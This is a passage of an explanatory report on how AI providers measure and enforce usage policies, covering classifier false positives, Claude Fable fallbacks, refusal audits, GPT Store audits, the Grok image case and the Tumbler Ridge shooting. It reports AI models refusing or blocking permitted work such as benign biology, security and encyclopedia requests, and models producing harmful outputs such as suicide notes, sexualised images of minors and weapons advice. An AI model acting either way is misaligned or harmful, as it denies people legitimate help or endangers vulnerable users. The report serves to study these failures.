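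Meta's precision is also a poor guide to what an AI provider can expect. In the third quarter of 2025, Meta removed less than 1% of all content, and wrongly removed less than 0.1%. At those upper limits, the false positive rate is about the same as in the opening example, but precision is 90% instead of 9% because roughly one item in a hundred broke a rule, compared with one in 10,000 in the example. Much of the content that broke rules is spam. Facebook removes hundreds of millions of pieces of spam a quarter, compared with fewer than 10 million pieces of content for violence and incitement. A provider looking for rare requests about weapons would need a far lower false positive rate to match Meta's precision.

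### What TikTok's 97.6% measures

TikTok removed about 112 million pieces of content in the EU in the second half of 2025, according to Social Media Today (2026). Automated systems handled 93.8% of the violating content without human review, and TikTok reported "97.6% of automated enforcement decisions being confirmed as correct". If that rate holds for all automated removals, about 2.5 million were wrong. In the quoted sentence, TikTok does not say who confirmed the decisions or how.

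TikTok has changed its definition of a correct decision before. The *DSA Transparency Report September 2023* (2023) bases accuracy on the outcomes of appeals and gives a figure of about 94%. It does not make clear whether the error rate is a share of all automated removals or only of those that users appealed. The next report counted a decision as accurate if it had been "upheld or maintained", and accuracy rose to 98.6%. That report also covered a wider range of automated actions, so the rise does not show that the classifiers had improved.

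A removal that nobody appeals presumably counts as "maintained", which can make a system look much more accurate than it is. If 100 of 1,000 removals are wrong, a quarter of the people affected by those mistakes appeal, and 80% of their appeals succeed, the company reverses 20 decisions and can report 98% accuracy, although its precision is 90%. Davy warns in *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency* against estimating precision from successful appeals for this reason, and adds that some groups are much more willing to appeal than others. TikTok's error rates by country in late 2023 ranged from 0.4% in Slovakia to 2.8% in Greece. Greek users may have been subject to more mistakes, or they may have appealed more often.

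The latest figure is lower than the 99.2% accuracy that TikTok's *Digital Services Act* (2025) reported for the first half of 2025. The apparent tripling of the error rate in six months may partly reflect changes in reporting. The total now included comments for the first time, as Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million* (2026) notes, and a new EU reporting template had come into use. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) requires services to report accuracy, precision and recall separately for each moderation system and to explain how they calculated them.

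Judging by worldwide figures, the error rate for videos may be higher than 2.4%. Together, Lanka Business Online's *TikTok releases Q3 2025 community guidelines enforcement report* and Business Cafe's *TikTok releases Q4 2025 Community Guidelines Enforcement Report* list about 380 million videos removed in the same half-year and 17.3 million reinstated, or 4.6%. These totals include removals by people as well as machines, and the reinstatement count excludes wrongful removals that TikTok never reconsidered.

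Meta's method is better because it does not depend on complaints. Meta's *Precision* (2025) explains that staff relabel a sample of removed content, sometimes with two reviewers and a third to settle disagreements. Meta then reports the result with a 95% range, which accounts for sampling error but not for a misreading of the policy that all the reviewers share, or for internal guidance stricter than the published rules.

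Neither company's headline figure includes recall, and a company can raise its precision by removing only the most obvious violations. In tests by Majumdar and colleagues, for example, Bluesky's existing system flagged nothing wrongly but missed most of the violations.

An AI provider that counted every unreversed block as correct would report accuracy close to 100%, because most people who are blocked rephrase the request or give up rather than appeal. Relabelling a sample, as Meta does, would give a more accurate figure, but an average could still hide a high error rate for security testers. Under the EU template, services are asked to describe how error rates vary between groups only "where possible". For an AI provider, the most useful groups would often be occupations, but it may not know its users' occupations.

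## Permitted requests that get blocked

AI providers and outside researchers have both published figures on wrong blocks, but they differ on what makes a block wrong. A provider usually counts an error when its classifier stops something it was not designed to stop. A researcher usually collects text that seems harmless to her and counts every refusal of it as an error. Neither method involves checking the request against the usage policy. When Fable 5 blocks the security engineer's exploit request, the provider counts no error, although the policy permits her test. A researcher who sees no harm in explicit fiction would count an error if Claude declined to write it, although Anthropic's terms prohibited sexually explicit content when Davidson and colleagues compared them.

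### Low averages

*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes filters that Anthropic's researchers trained to block help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. On real user requests, the filters raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports a refusal rate of 0.05% for the successor system during the first week after deployment. Both figures include correct refusals, but very few people ask for help with such weapons, so most of the refused requests were probably permitted.

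These averages cover everyone, including people who want recipes or help with an email. The 2025 filters wrongly blocked 1.5% of chemistry questions from MMLU, a general test of school and university subjects, and 26% of chemistry questions from GPQA, which are at postgraduate level. The researchers counted these blocks as mistakes because they reasonably assumed that exam questions are harmless. Larger classifiers generally made fewer of these mistakes at the same level of resistance to attack, so the researchers attributed the mistakes more to the classifier's limited ability than to the method.

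Even if a classifier blocks many of chemists' requests, the overall refusal rate hardly changes. If one request in a thousand were postgraduate chemistry and a classifier blocked 26% of those, that rate would rise by less than 0.03 percentage points.

When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it said that the model's safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. This figure can't be compared directly with the 0.05% figure for requests, because a session can contain many messages. If each session had twenty messages and triggers were spread independently, 5% of sessions would mean about 0.26% of messages. The share of messages could be higher if triggers cluster in a few people's sessions. The 5% figure again includes correct triggers, as well as the harmless biology questions that Anthropic knowingly blocked.

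According to Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, Anthropic estimated that the model's limits on frontier AI development affected about 0.03% of traffic. Anthropic first applied the limits covertly. When it made them visible after protests, it warned that false positives would increase.

### An answer from a weaker model

For most of these triggers, the system passed the request to a less capable Claude model, which Anthropic calls a fallback. The user still gets a reply, but a fallback counts as a block because a classifier's score has limited what she receives.

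Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* describes how the Claude apps rerun a flagged request on another model in the same conversation. Opus 4.8 answers requests about offensive cybersecurity, and Opus 5 answers those about biology, chemistry and frontier model development. Neither answers attempts to extract the model's hidden reasoning. Businesses using the API must set up fallbacks themselves, and until they do, a flagged request stops.

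According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, Opus 5.5 hands dual-use biology requests to Opus 5 and higher-risk security requests to Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 has its own safeguards, so it may block a permitted request again.

After a fallback, the conversation stays on the weaker model until the user switches back, and her original request may then trigger the classifier again unless she edits it. One wrong flag can disrupt an afternoon's work, so a count of flagged messages can understate the effect. The classifiers check everything the model reads, including files, search results and stored memory, so the flag may have nothing to do with what she typed. A programmer fixing a web application could lose access to Fable because the project folder contains an old security report.

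How much a user loses when a request goes to Opus 5 instead of Fable 5.1 depends on the task. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that Fable 5.1 scored 52.6% and Opus 5 scored 29.0% on Terminal-Bench-Science, a set of scientific research tasks for AI agents. A biologist whose research question goes to Opus 5 may get a much worse answer, while someone asking what a blood test means may notice no difference. Automated work can fail completely. On OSWorld 2.0, which tests whether a model can operate a computer, Fable 5.1 scored zero on the tasks where its safeguards intervened.

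The user pays for the Opus answer at Opus rates, and sometimes for the blocked request as well. Anthropic charges for requests that its classifiers for biology, model development and distillation (training another model on Claude's outputs) stop before any output appears. The charge is meant to disrupt coordinated attacks on the safeguards, but honest users pay it too when the classifiers misjudge them. Anthropic says these three categories had its lowest false positive rates as of September 2026. Cybersecurity therefore had a higher rate than biology, although the company gives no figure for either.

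### What the 85% and 60% reductions measure

Anthropic has announced two large reductions in blocks on Fable models, but its descriptions of them vary. In August, it reported an 85% cut in all biology-related fallbacks. When it launched Fable 5.1 in September, it gave the same figure for benign requests about elementary biology and medicine. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported 85% fewer interventions on medical or biology questions.

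If the 85% reduction covers only elementary questions, it doesn't apply to a virologist's work, which the system still sends to Opus by design. The percentage also doesn't show how many blocks remain. Fable 5 launched with almost all biology questions blocked, so an 85% cut would leave roughly one in seven still going to a weaker model, if people kept asking the same mix of questions.

The cybersecurity figure is harder to interpret. Anthropic says in one place that its new safeguards block 60% fewer false positives, and in another that users of Claude Code, its programming tool, can expect about 60% fewer interventions per session. Interventions include correct blocks, so these are different quantities. Part of the reduction came from a rule change that lets Fable 5.1 look for software vulnerabilities.

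Suppose the old safeguards intervened 100 times in 1,000 sessions, and 40 of those interventions blocked vulnerability searches. Allowing the searches would reduce the total to 60 even if the classifier had not improved. The old classifier may have been right to stop many of them given its intended purpose, but many of the blocks were over-enforcement under the usage policy, which allows people to look for flaws in systems they own or are authorised to test. The change therefore brought enforcement closer to the policy, whether or not it made the classifier more accurate.

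In its document on Fable 5.1's safety testing, Anthropic defines false positives as "uses the classifier is not intended to block". Fable 5.1 produces fewer of these than Fable 5 did at launch, but its safeguards are still more likely to trigger than those on Opus 5, a weaker model. Anthropic kept a wide safety margin because Fable 5.1 is better at cyberattacks, so its safeguards can block more permitted work than Opus 5's despite the improved classifier.

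### Tests by outside researchers

Early tests checked whether models refused safe requests because they contained alarming words. XSTest, released in 2023, contains 250 safe questions, such as how to kill a Python process (a running program). OR-Bench followed in 2024 with 80,000 machine-written prompts. These tests are good at catching a model that mistakes "kill" for a threat, but specialists now face a different problem because their requests really do resemble dangerous ones.

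*BioFirewall* (2026) tested three Claude models on 844 biological sequences, the strings of letters that describe genes and proteins. The researchers had labelled each sequence as toxic or benign, and they recorded how often the models refused to deal with a sequence at all.

| Model | Refused toxins | Refused benign sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 82.8% | 37.6% |
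| Claude Opus 4.8 | 76.4% | 6.6% |

Opus 4.8 refused almost as many toxins as Sonnet 5, a difference within the margin of error, but less than a fifth as many benign sequences. At least on this task, then, caution about toxins does not require a high rate of wrong refusals. Haiku 4.5 agreed to assess every sequence. It approved every toxin and rejected only one benign sequence, over invalid codes.

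The study also showed that a model's results depend heavily on how refusals are scored. One method excludes refusals and scores only the sequences the model assessed. Another counts every refusal as a judgement that the sequence is hazardous. The share of toxins a model appears to detect differs about tenfold between the two methods. Because the first method also excludes wrongful refusals, a model could refuse more than a third of benign sequences and still show a low false positive rate. Published rates can be compared only when the scoring method is known.

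Most tests run once, although providers change their systems all the time. Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, built AI Watchman, a system that runs the same test every two weeks. They collected 3,121 Wikipedia pages on 421 social and political topics and asked models to repeat the text. They assumed that encyclopedia articles are neutral and should rarely be refused. By September 2025 GPT-4.1 was refusing 3.9% of the pages and GPT-5 1.2%. DeepSeek, a Chinese model, refused 2.5% in English and 2.7% in Chinese translation.

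GPT-5, which OpenAI had said would refuse less, looks far more permissive than GPT-4.1 largely because it rarely gives the length of the page as a reason for refusing. About 70% of GPT-4.1's refusals gave that reason, compared with 5% of GPT-5's. Without those refusals, the rates are roughly 1.2% and 1.1%. Dai and colleagues doubt that length was always the real reason, since GPT-4.1 declined to repeat a page on the persecution of Uyghurs in China as too long and sensitive, yet repeated longer pages more than 380 times. The request is also unusual, since few people want a whole article repeated to them. A model that declines may offer a summary, so the user may lose less than the refusal rate suggests.

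The audit's clearest evidence of error concerns OpenAI's moderation endpoint, a classifier that scores text for violence, sexual content and other categories. It flagged 2.4% of the pages, and 81.5% of its flags were for violence. OpenAI treats neutral accounts of violence in context as acceptable in its description of the classifier. But the endpoint flagged a page on human rights in Turkmenistan, and it flagged a biographical page because it described the car accident that killed Joe Biden's first wife and daughter. These are mistakes by OpenAI's standard as well as the researchers'. The endpoint returns only scores and labels, so the product using it determines whether a flag becomes a block.

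Repeating the test also showed changes that OpenAI had not announced. In the second half of August 2025, GPT-4.1's refusal rate for pages about Israel's global image rose from 20% to 60%, while GPT-5's did not rise. In early September, GPT-5 began refusing two pages about abortion, which raised its refusal rate in that category from 0% to 20%. Each percentage is based on only about ten pages, so a couple of refusals could be mistaken for a policy change.

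To test whether the abortion refusals were due to chance, the researchers gave GPT-4.1 several pages to repeat, 100 times each. It never fully repeated the main page on abortion. It refused a page on anti-abortion movements 75 times, though it had not refused that page before, and never refused an unrelated page on skilled workers. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain the refusals, but the cause is unknown. The researchers speculate about a connection to a bill on abortion medication that Texas legislators passed the same week.

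The study also cites earlier audits which found that moderation systems are more likely to wrongly flag identity-related text than other text. One likely reason is that a slur can be friendly within the group it describes, as with the reclaimed slurs in *Policy Over Purpose*, even though it would be an insult from a stranger.

*Mapping the Stochastic Penal Colony* (Grimm, 2026) gives a personal account of using OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2 in July 2022 and finds its moderation "exhaustively punitive". Grimm makes no statistical claim, and one person's experience of a four-year-old product can't give an error rate. Grimm also draws attention to the constant threat of suspension. Users who fear losing their accounts may stop making permitted requests, and a block rate would not count the requests they held back.

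### Whose work gets interrupted

Security staff probably get blocked the most. Anthropic tells users of Fable models to "expect high fallback rates" for cybersecurity, even though the models can help with routine tasks. Rob T. Lee, chief AI officer of the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, tried Fable 5 soon after its launch. He told CSO that the system sent his routine work on incident response, detection and basic forensics to Opus 4.8.

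Anthropic later listed incident response and log analysis among the benign uses that its classifiers are not meant to block. If Lee's requests were as routine as he says, these blocks were errors under both the company's standard and the policy. One expert's first impressions aren't enough to estimate how common such errors are, but they do show that people who aren't writing exploits can be blocked too.

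The same filters also flag requests from programmers with no interest in security. Anthropic did not say how many more of these requests its retrained June classifier flagged. SC Media's *Anthropic’s Opus 4.7 safeguards reportedly hinder legitimate use, sparking user complaints* describes complaints about an earlier model from developers and researchers, who said that its classifier blocked harmless work. Anthropic has acknowledged that many users called Fable's safeguards "overly broad".

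Complaints come from people annoyed enough to write, so they are a poor basis for estimating how often permitted requests get blocked. But they sometimes show how blocks affect the provider's business. Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between AI models, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of these interventions.

When a professional biologist's request falls back to Opus, that is often what Anthropic intends. Fable still sends Opus a large share of dual-use questions, including those on virology, toxicology and drug design, and Anthropic does not recommend Fable for professional biology research. Clinicians have been in a better position since August, when Anthropic said Fable 5 would help them more with clinical tasks, though it gave no separate figure for them. A doctor treating a poisoning may still have more trouble than one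 reading a scan, because toxicology remains on the restricted list.

The moderation endpoint may flag permitted work by writers who deal with violence. Dai and colleagues found that it flagged descriptions of police dramas and films, and they cite an earlier audit in which it was stricter about television violence than age ratings would suggest. It also labelled an account of sexual misconduct allegations against the musician Sean Combs as violent, so journalists and biographers may have the same difficulty as novelists. Where the provider's terms forbid explicit sexual writing, however, blocking it enforces those terms.

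The evidence on language comes from a single comparison, in which DeepSeek refused about 31% of pages on subjects sensitive in China in both English and Chinese. The result may not hold for languages with fewer speakers. DeepSeek may well have intended many of these refusals, because Chinese law requires generated content to reflect "core socialist values".

### Verification for specialists

Providers can ask about a person's job in advance, since a classifier can't infer it from a short request. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program loosens the cyber filters for approved applicants. Anthropic asks applicants for details about themselves and their organisation, a description of their security work, and confirmation that they have the security controls required for their level of access.

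Members at the lowest level, Defense Access, have until 15 December 2026 to adopt a login method that resists phishing and to stop using API keys, the reusable codes that identify a customer's software to Anthropic. Until then, their keys expire every seven days. Members normally also have to let Anthropic retain their data to check for misuse, although some organisations with an exemption can join without this.

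Strict conditions make sense because anyone who stole a member's login would also get the looser filters, but such conditions exclude many people whose work complies with the policy. Individuals can apply only for Defense Access and need a paid plan. A freelance bug bounty hunter cannot get the middle tier, which covers exploit development, even though the usage policy names bug bounty work as permitted.

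A consultancy that tests other companies' systems can join, but its membership covers only its own code and infrastructure. It must apply separately for each service it sells, name a company officer who will sign off on it, and give clients only finished work, such as a report or patched code. Anthropic is not yet reviewing applications for products that customers would run themselves, such as a vulnerability scanner.

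Anthropic may also turn away organisations it can't verify or whose main business is not defensive security. It considers whether someone could compel an organisation to hand over its access, and it is more cautious about those that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. For the highest level of access, it reviews each new organisation with the US government. A small security firm in a country that Anthropic considers risky could remain blocked even if it followed the usage policy.

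Eligibility for the programme can also depend on the cloud service a customer uses. Amazon Bedrock, through which some businesses use Claude, does not yet support human review of flags, and only Bedrock customers with a data-retention exemption can join.

The schemes for biology are aimed at institutions. Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program loosens filters for professional research and development but keeps the company's other safeguards. Anthropic had enrolled the first participants by September 2026, in partnership with the US government, and planned to expand access. OpenAI's Life Science Research Special Access Program is for selected institutions with service agreements, and OpenAI reviews factors such as biosafety and security controls before granting access. OpenAI acknowledges that its standard safeguards can create "high friction for some researchers". A student or independent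 scientist with the same question as an approved laboratory may have no comparable way to get an answer.

Verification is little help to a programmer whose debugging request looks suspicious, or to a novelist, who has no employer or licence to cite. They depend on better classifiers. Anthropic is also working to use "account trust signals" on Opus 5 and 5.5. This could spare people from having to apply, but the company does not list the signals, so a user can't tell what would help or hurt her standing.

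The programmes could help Anthropic measure how often it blocks permitted requests, because it knows what verified members do for a living and keeps much of their traffic. It could run the standard classifier on a sample of that traffic without acting on the scores, then count how many requests from known defenders the classifier would have blocked. Reviewers would have to check those requests against the policy, since a verified member can still break it. The result would be less accurate for freelancers and small firms outside the programmes, whose requests may look different.

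## Prohibited uses that are not stopped

People who get an answer the policy forbids rarely report it. Most public evidence of under-enforcement therefore comes from researchers who looked for it, or from investigations after someone was hurt.

### Twenty reports from one account

In its usage policies, OpenAI forbids promoting or facilitating suicide, self-harm and disordered eating, and promises "a simple way to report misuse". In September 2025 the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, tested how OpenAI handled such reports. CCDH's *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports* describes how researchers created an account for Mimi, an invented 13-year-old girl in Dublin, and held two conversations with ChatGPT, one about self-harm and suicide and one about eating disorders. The answers included fictional suicide notes and instructions for very low-calorie diets.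 The next day the researchers reported the 20 most harmful answers one by one, through OpenAI's form for EU users, and watched Mimi's inbox for two weeks.

OpenAI replied once, after seven days. The reply did not identify which report it was answering, and it offered no next step.

The 5% response rate is weak evidence of how OpenAI treats reports in general. A single account filed all 20 reports on one day about two conversations, so OpenAI may have handled them as one complaint. It may also have acted on some without replying. The researchers used their own definition of harm instead of the policy's, and ChatGPT was reluctant to give some of the answers, so the test does not show how often a real teenager would receive them. Still, a child who followed OpenAI's reporting instructions could get no reply to 19 of her 20 reports.

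The policy wording quoted above is newer than the test. According to OpenAI's *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026), the latest version clarifies protections for children and teenagers and now forbids promoting unhealthy dieting to minors. That version sets no deadline for answering a report.

### Rule-breaking GPTs in a public store

Custom GPTs are easier for outsiders to check than private chats. A custom GPT is a version of ChatGPT that a user has set up with instructions, files or links to other services. Its builder can publish it in OpenAI's GPT Store after a review that combines automated and human checks.

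Shen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *GPTracker*, collected the public listings of most of the GPTs they could find and looked for ones that openly advertised a prohibited purpose. Rodriguez, Seymour and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safer Chatbots*, put test questions to GPTs in three areas. For Ogundoyin, Ikram and Masood (2026), in *Do No Harm?*, an AI model judged the listings of medical GPTs. Their results are far apart:

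| Audit | GPTs examined | What counted as a violation | Share in violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and colleagues | 755,297, March to October 2024 | A prohibited purpose visible in the listing | 0.27% |
| Rodriguez and colleagues | 782 romantic, academic and cybersecurity GPTs | At least one prohibited answer to five questions | 58.7% |
| Ogundoyin and colleagues | 1,500 medical GPTs, January 2026 | A listing with a high risk score | 49.8% |

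Most of the difference comes from the methods. Shen and colleagues counted a GPT only if two researchers agreed that its listing showed a violation, so any GPT with an innocent description passed. Rodriguez and colleagues searched for words such as "girlfriend" and "homework", which led them to GPTs that were likely to break a rule, and they failed a GPT if it gave a single bad answer.

The results also varied by rule. Rodriguez and colleagues found violations in 98% of romantic GPTs, about two-thirds of academic ones and 7.4% of cybersecurity ones. OpenAI's rule at the time read "We don't allow GPTs dedicated to fostering romantic companionship". Searching the store for "girlfriend" brought up GPTs that offered this, so OpenAI could have found them without a better classifier. OpenAI's November 2026 usage policies do not mention romantic companionship, so some of these GPTs might now be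 allowed.

Shen and colleagues reported 1,804 rule-breaking GPTs to OpenAI on 11 September 2024. Two weeks later, 1,316 of them (73%) were gone, the largest wave of removals in their data. They also found five builders who had published a new rule-breaking GPT after an earlier one was removed. When Rodriguez and colleagues emailed their evidence, OpenAI replied within five days and asked them to report each GPT through a public form, which the researchers said was not feasible for so many. Two weeks later, seven of the GPTs they had reported were gone.

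Cost does not explain why OpenAI left the search to outsiders. Rodriguez and colleagues spent about $10 generating questions and judging answers for all 782 GPTs. At that rate, testing every GPT in the larger audit against one rule would cost less than $10,000. People would still have to check the results before removing anything, and that would cost far more.

Removing a GPT may also achieve little if ordinary ChatGPT gives the same answers. Rodriguez and colleagues put the same questions to GPT-4, one of the models the GPTs were built on. Of the 382 cases where a custom GPT had failed and the comparison worked, GPT-4 also failed in 348 (91%). A student who loses access to an essay-writing GPT can get the essay from ordinary ChatGPT.

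### Rules about what happens outside the chat

The academic results also depend on what counts as a violation. The researchers judged that a popular GPT, advertised for querying and summarising documents, broke the rules because it wrote a complete university-level essay on request. OpenAI's policy forbids "academic dishonesty", but the dishonest act is handing in the essay as one's own work. A teacher who wants a sample essay for a class to mark could send the same request as a student who plans to submit it. Blocking every such request would also stop the teacher, while blocking only those that mention an assignment would mainly catch students who are open about what they are doing.

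Rules on disclosure pose the same problem. xAI's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2025) told users to "disclose your use of AI assistance", and its successor, SpaceXSI's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026), forbids "not being transparent regarding your use of AI". Someone who asks the company's chatbot, Grok, for a newspaper column has not yet broken either rule. He may break one if he emails the column to an editor without disclosing that he used AI, but the provider does not see that email.

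Human review is just as hard to observe. OpenAI forbids offering others an AI tool that gives tailored advice that requires a licence unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved. It also forbids automating high-stakes actions in areas such as employment, housing and insurance without human review. Suppose a company sends 500 job applications to a model and asks for a ranking. A classifier can detect that the company is hiring, but the traffic looks the same whether a manager reads all 500 applications or software rejects the bottom 400.

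The finding that half of medical GPTs broke the rules is weakened because a store listing does not reveal whether a doctor checks the advice. Ogundoyin and colleagues call OpenAI's rule vague and say they had to turn it into concrete criteria themselves. Human reviewers agreed with the AI judge in about nine cases out of ten, but they read the same listings. The sample also gave extra weight to popular GPTs, which had the highest violation rate, 54.3%, compared with 33.6% for the least used. Shen and colleagues left legal, financial and health advice out of their audit because they found OpenAI's guidance on those subjects too unclear.

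OpenAI also prohibits political campaigning, which has clearer signs for a classifier to detect. A leaflet urging people to vote for a named candidate is easy to recognise, although a civics teacher or a novelist might ask for one too. Shen and colleagues found only 26 GPTs that openly offered help with campaigning or lobbying, with an average of 59 interactions each. This count leaves out any campaign tool with a neutral description, and the audit did not test whether ordinary ChatGPT would write campaign material.

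A provider needs outside evidence to enforce rules on disclosure or professional review, as it does for authorised security testing. For example, it could require a business customer to document who reviews the model's decisions, and could then check that the review takes place. It could also take reports from teachers, patients or rejected job applicants, although they often won't know which company's model was involved. Even without such evidence, honest users can learn from a written rule what the provider expects, and the provider has grounds to act if proof turns up later.

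But nobody can calculate recall for these rules from chat records alone, because reviewers who sampled conversations for missed violations would have the same incomplete information as the classifier. A provider that publishes a recall figure for its whole policy should say which rules the figure leaves out.

### Grok's images of real people

Requests also often lack evidence of consent. When a user asks an image generator to change someone's clothes in a photograph, the system usually has no way to determine whether that person agreed. But consent was irrelevant to one of the rules involved in the Grok case, the ban on sexualising children. xAI's 2025 policy prohibited this as well as "depicting likenesses of persons in a pornographic manner". According to Bloomberg Law's *Grok Makes Sexual Images of Kids as Users Test AI Guardrails* (2026), Grok nevertheless responded to users' prompts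 by publishing images of minors in minimal clothing on X, xAI's social network.

Because these images were public, researchers could study them within days. The research group AI Forensics examined 50,000 posts mentioning Grok from 25 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. Computer Weekly reports that 53% contained people in "minimal attire", and that 81% of those people presented as women. These figures do not give a violation rate, because a picture of an adult in a bikini is not necessarily pornographic and some of the people shown may have consented. The rule protecting children was much clearer, so its wording can't explain why Grok produced images that broke it.

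Reuters' *UK demands answers from Grok over AI misuse* (2026) quotes an early post from the chatbot's own account that blamed "lapses in safeguards" and promised urgent fixes. xAI did not respond to Bloomberg's request for comment. The company restricted image generation and editing the following week. Bloomberg's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026) reported that on 14 January xAI announced it had stopped the Grok account from editing images of real people to put them in revealing clothing.

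Blocking a whole type of edit avoids the need to guess about consent. It also stops some legitimate work, such as a swimwear company editing a photograph with the model's permission. That tradeoff seems reasonable for images that can humiliate someone who never used the service.

The fix was incomplete at first. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) noted that the changes reportedly covered the Grok chatbot's public posts but not the separate Grok Assistant on X. It also cited reports that people in the UK, France and Belgium could still generate images of real people in swimwear on the morning of 15 January. Months later, WIRED found that Grok was still hosting sexualised deepfakes of famous women, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*.

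Ofcom, Britain's media regulator, had opened a formal investigation into X on 12 January. Ofcom (2026) welcomed the new measures but kept the investigation open, and in February it set out the limits on how the UK's Online Safety Act applies to AI chatbots. The written policy is now issued under the name SpaceXSI, and the version in force since August 2026 explicitly prohibits "undressing or nudifying real persons", which the 2025 version did not mention. That makes it easier to justify action against someone who edits a stranger's photograph in this way, but the company still has to detect or prevent the edit.

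### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed her mother and her 11-year-old brother at home, then five students and an educator at a local school, and then herself. About 25 other people were injured, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026). OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025.

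O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, described the decision in a letter to Canada's AI minister. An automated system detected the account. Human reviewers then considered whether it had broken the usage policy and whether OpenAI should tell the police. The company closed the account but did not contact the police, because it had not identified the "credible and imminent planning" it required for a referral. Fortune (2026), citing The Wall Street Journal, reports that about a dozen employees debated whether to alert the authorities.

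This enforcement was successful by the standard of the usage policy, since the system found a violation, people confirmed it and the user lost her account. The case would also count as a success in a calculation of precision or recall. But a ban only removes access to a service. This one did not alert anyone who could have intervened in person, and OpenAI had no further messages on that account to help it judge whether the danger was growing.

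The ban did not keep her off ChatGPT either. OpenAI had a system for detecting banned users who return, but the company discovered her second account only after her name became public, and then gave the account to the police. *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises 'serious questions' about OpenAI* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026) describes a Mother Jones investigation which found that she was still using ChatGPT on the day of the attack. OpenAI declined to tell Mother Jones whether its systems had ever flagged the second account, so outsiders can't tell whether the classifiers missed her later messages or OpenAI failed to act on a flag.

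The model's own safeguards may have failed as well. *Report alleges ChatGPT gave Tumbler Ridge advice on making 3D-printed weapons* (Joveski, 2026) covers an allegation from November that ChatGPT advised the shooter on weapon accessories in the months before the attack. OpenAI's current policy forbids using its services to develop or use weapons. The company faces multiple lawsuits over the attack, according to MobileSyrup's *Report details disturbing ways ChatGPT aided the Tumbler Ridge shooter* (2026).

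OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town in April. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient". By then OpenAI had committed to several changes:

- **Police referrals:** OpenAI made its criteria more flexible, so a user no longer has to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack. It also promised a direct point of contact for Canadian police.
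- **Returning users:** It promised to get better at detecting people who open new accounts after a ban, starting with those who pose the highest risk.
- **Thresholds:** It promised to review periodically the thresholds at which its automated systems detect possible violence.

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), published in April, adds that a ban may extend to a user's other accounts.

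Nobody can know whether a police referral in June 2025 would have prevented the shooting. Under looser criteria, most referrals would probably concern people who were no threat, because planned attacks are very rare and many people write about violence without planning any. Some of those people might then stop discussing violent thoughts with anyone. Even so, a referral can be worth making if officers can look into it quietly, because people could die if a warning is missed.

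O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would refer the shooter's first account to the police if it discovered the account today. She also wrote that the company had begun revising its criteria with outside experts "several months ago", apparently before the attack. New criteria don't affect an old case unless someone reopens it, and in March the AI minister, Evan Solomon, asked OpenAI to review again every message it had flagged in the past year, as Osman (2026) reported in *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons*.

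## Suspending an account

OpenAI closed the Tumbler Ridge shooter's first account after an automated system flagged activity on it and human reviewers judged that the activity broke the rules. Providers also suspend accounts on weaker evidence, and sometimes for reasons unrelated to what the user typed. A mistaken suspension harms the user far more than one blocked answer, because the user can lose paid work, stored conversations and, at some companies, access to services unrelated to AI.

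### How violations add up

According to OpenAI's EU transparency report for 2024, its software keeps a history of each account's policy violations and automatically warns the user that the account could be terminated. If the misuse continues, OpenAI may cut off the service involved, close the whole account, or both. The company says it automated this step to teach people the rules at scale and to act promptly and consistently against those who keep breaking them.

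Software counts the violations, but people usually decide whether a flagged message is one. According to OpenAI, the violations that can lead to termination are "typically a result of manual review by human agents". This review makes a large difference to an innocent user. In the earlier example, someone who sent 1,000 permitted messages to a classifier with a 0.1% false positive rate had about an 8% chance of three or more wrong flags. If a reviewer checks each flag and wrongly confirms one in ten, the chance of three or more confirmed violations falls to about 0.015%. The security engineer benefits less, because a reviewer who misreads her first exploit request will probably misread the next ones too.

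OpenAI does not say how many violations lead to a ban or whether old ones expire. Keeping the number private makes some sense, because a violator who knew the limit was three could stop at two. But it also means that a user who has been warned can't tell how close she is to losing her account. Publishing how long a violation stays on the record would help honest users much more than violators.

A single act can also be enough for a suspension, and OpenAI gives the example of uploading child sexual abuse material. When its classifiers flag an image or video, the system temporarily removes the file and a moderator examines it. If the moderator finds it illegal, OpenAI removes it permanently and reports it to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. If it is legal, staff assess it under the usage policies. If a parent uploads a photo of a toddler's rash to ask what it might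 be, the system could temporarily remove the photo, but a moderator would examine it before OpenAI reported it.

Anthropic's help page on appeals lists repeated violations of the usage policy as one reason for a ban. Anthropic also warns users when it believes their prompts break the policy. For API customers, these warnings depend on thresholds for the whole account, so the travel firm with a help bot built on Claude could get a warning because of what a few of its passengers typed.

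### Grounds unrelated to content

The same help page lists creating an account from an unsupported location and breaching the terms of service. Anthropic's usage policy also prohibits automated account creation, returning after a ban, paying with stolen cards, and reselling access to Claude, including through services that route other people's requests through a consumer subscription. A user can break all of these rules while making only harmless requests.

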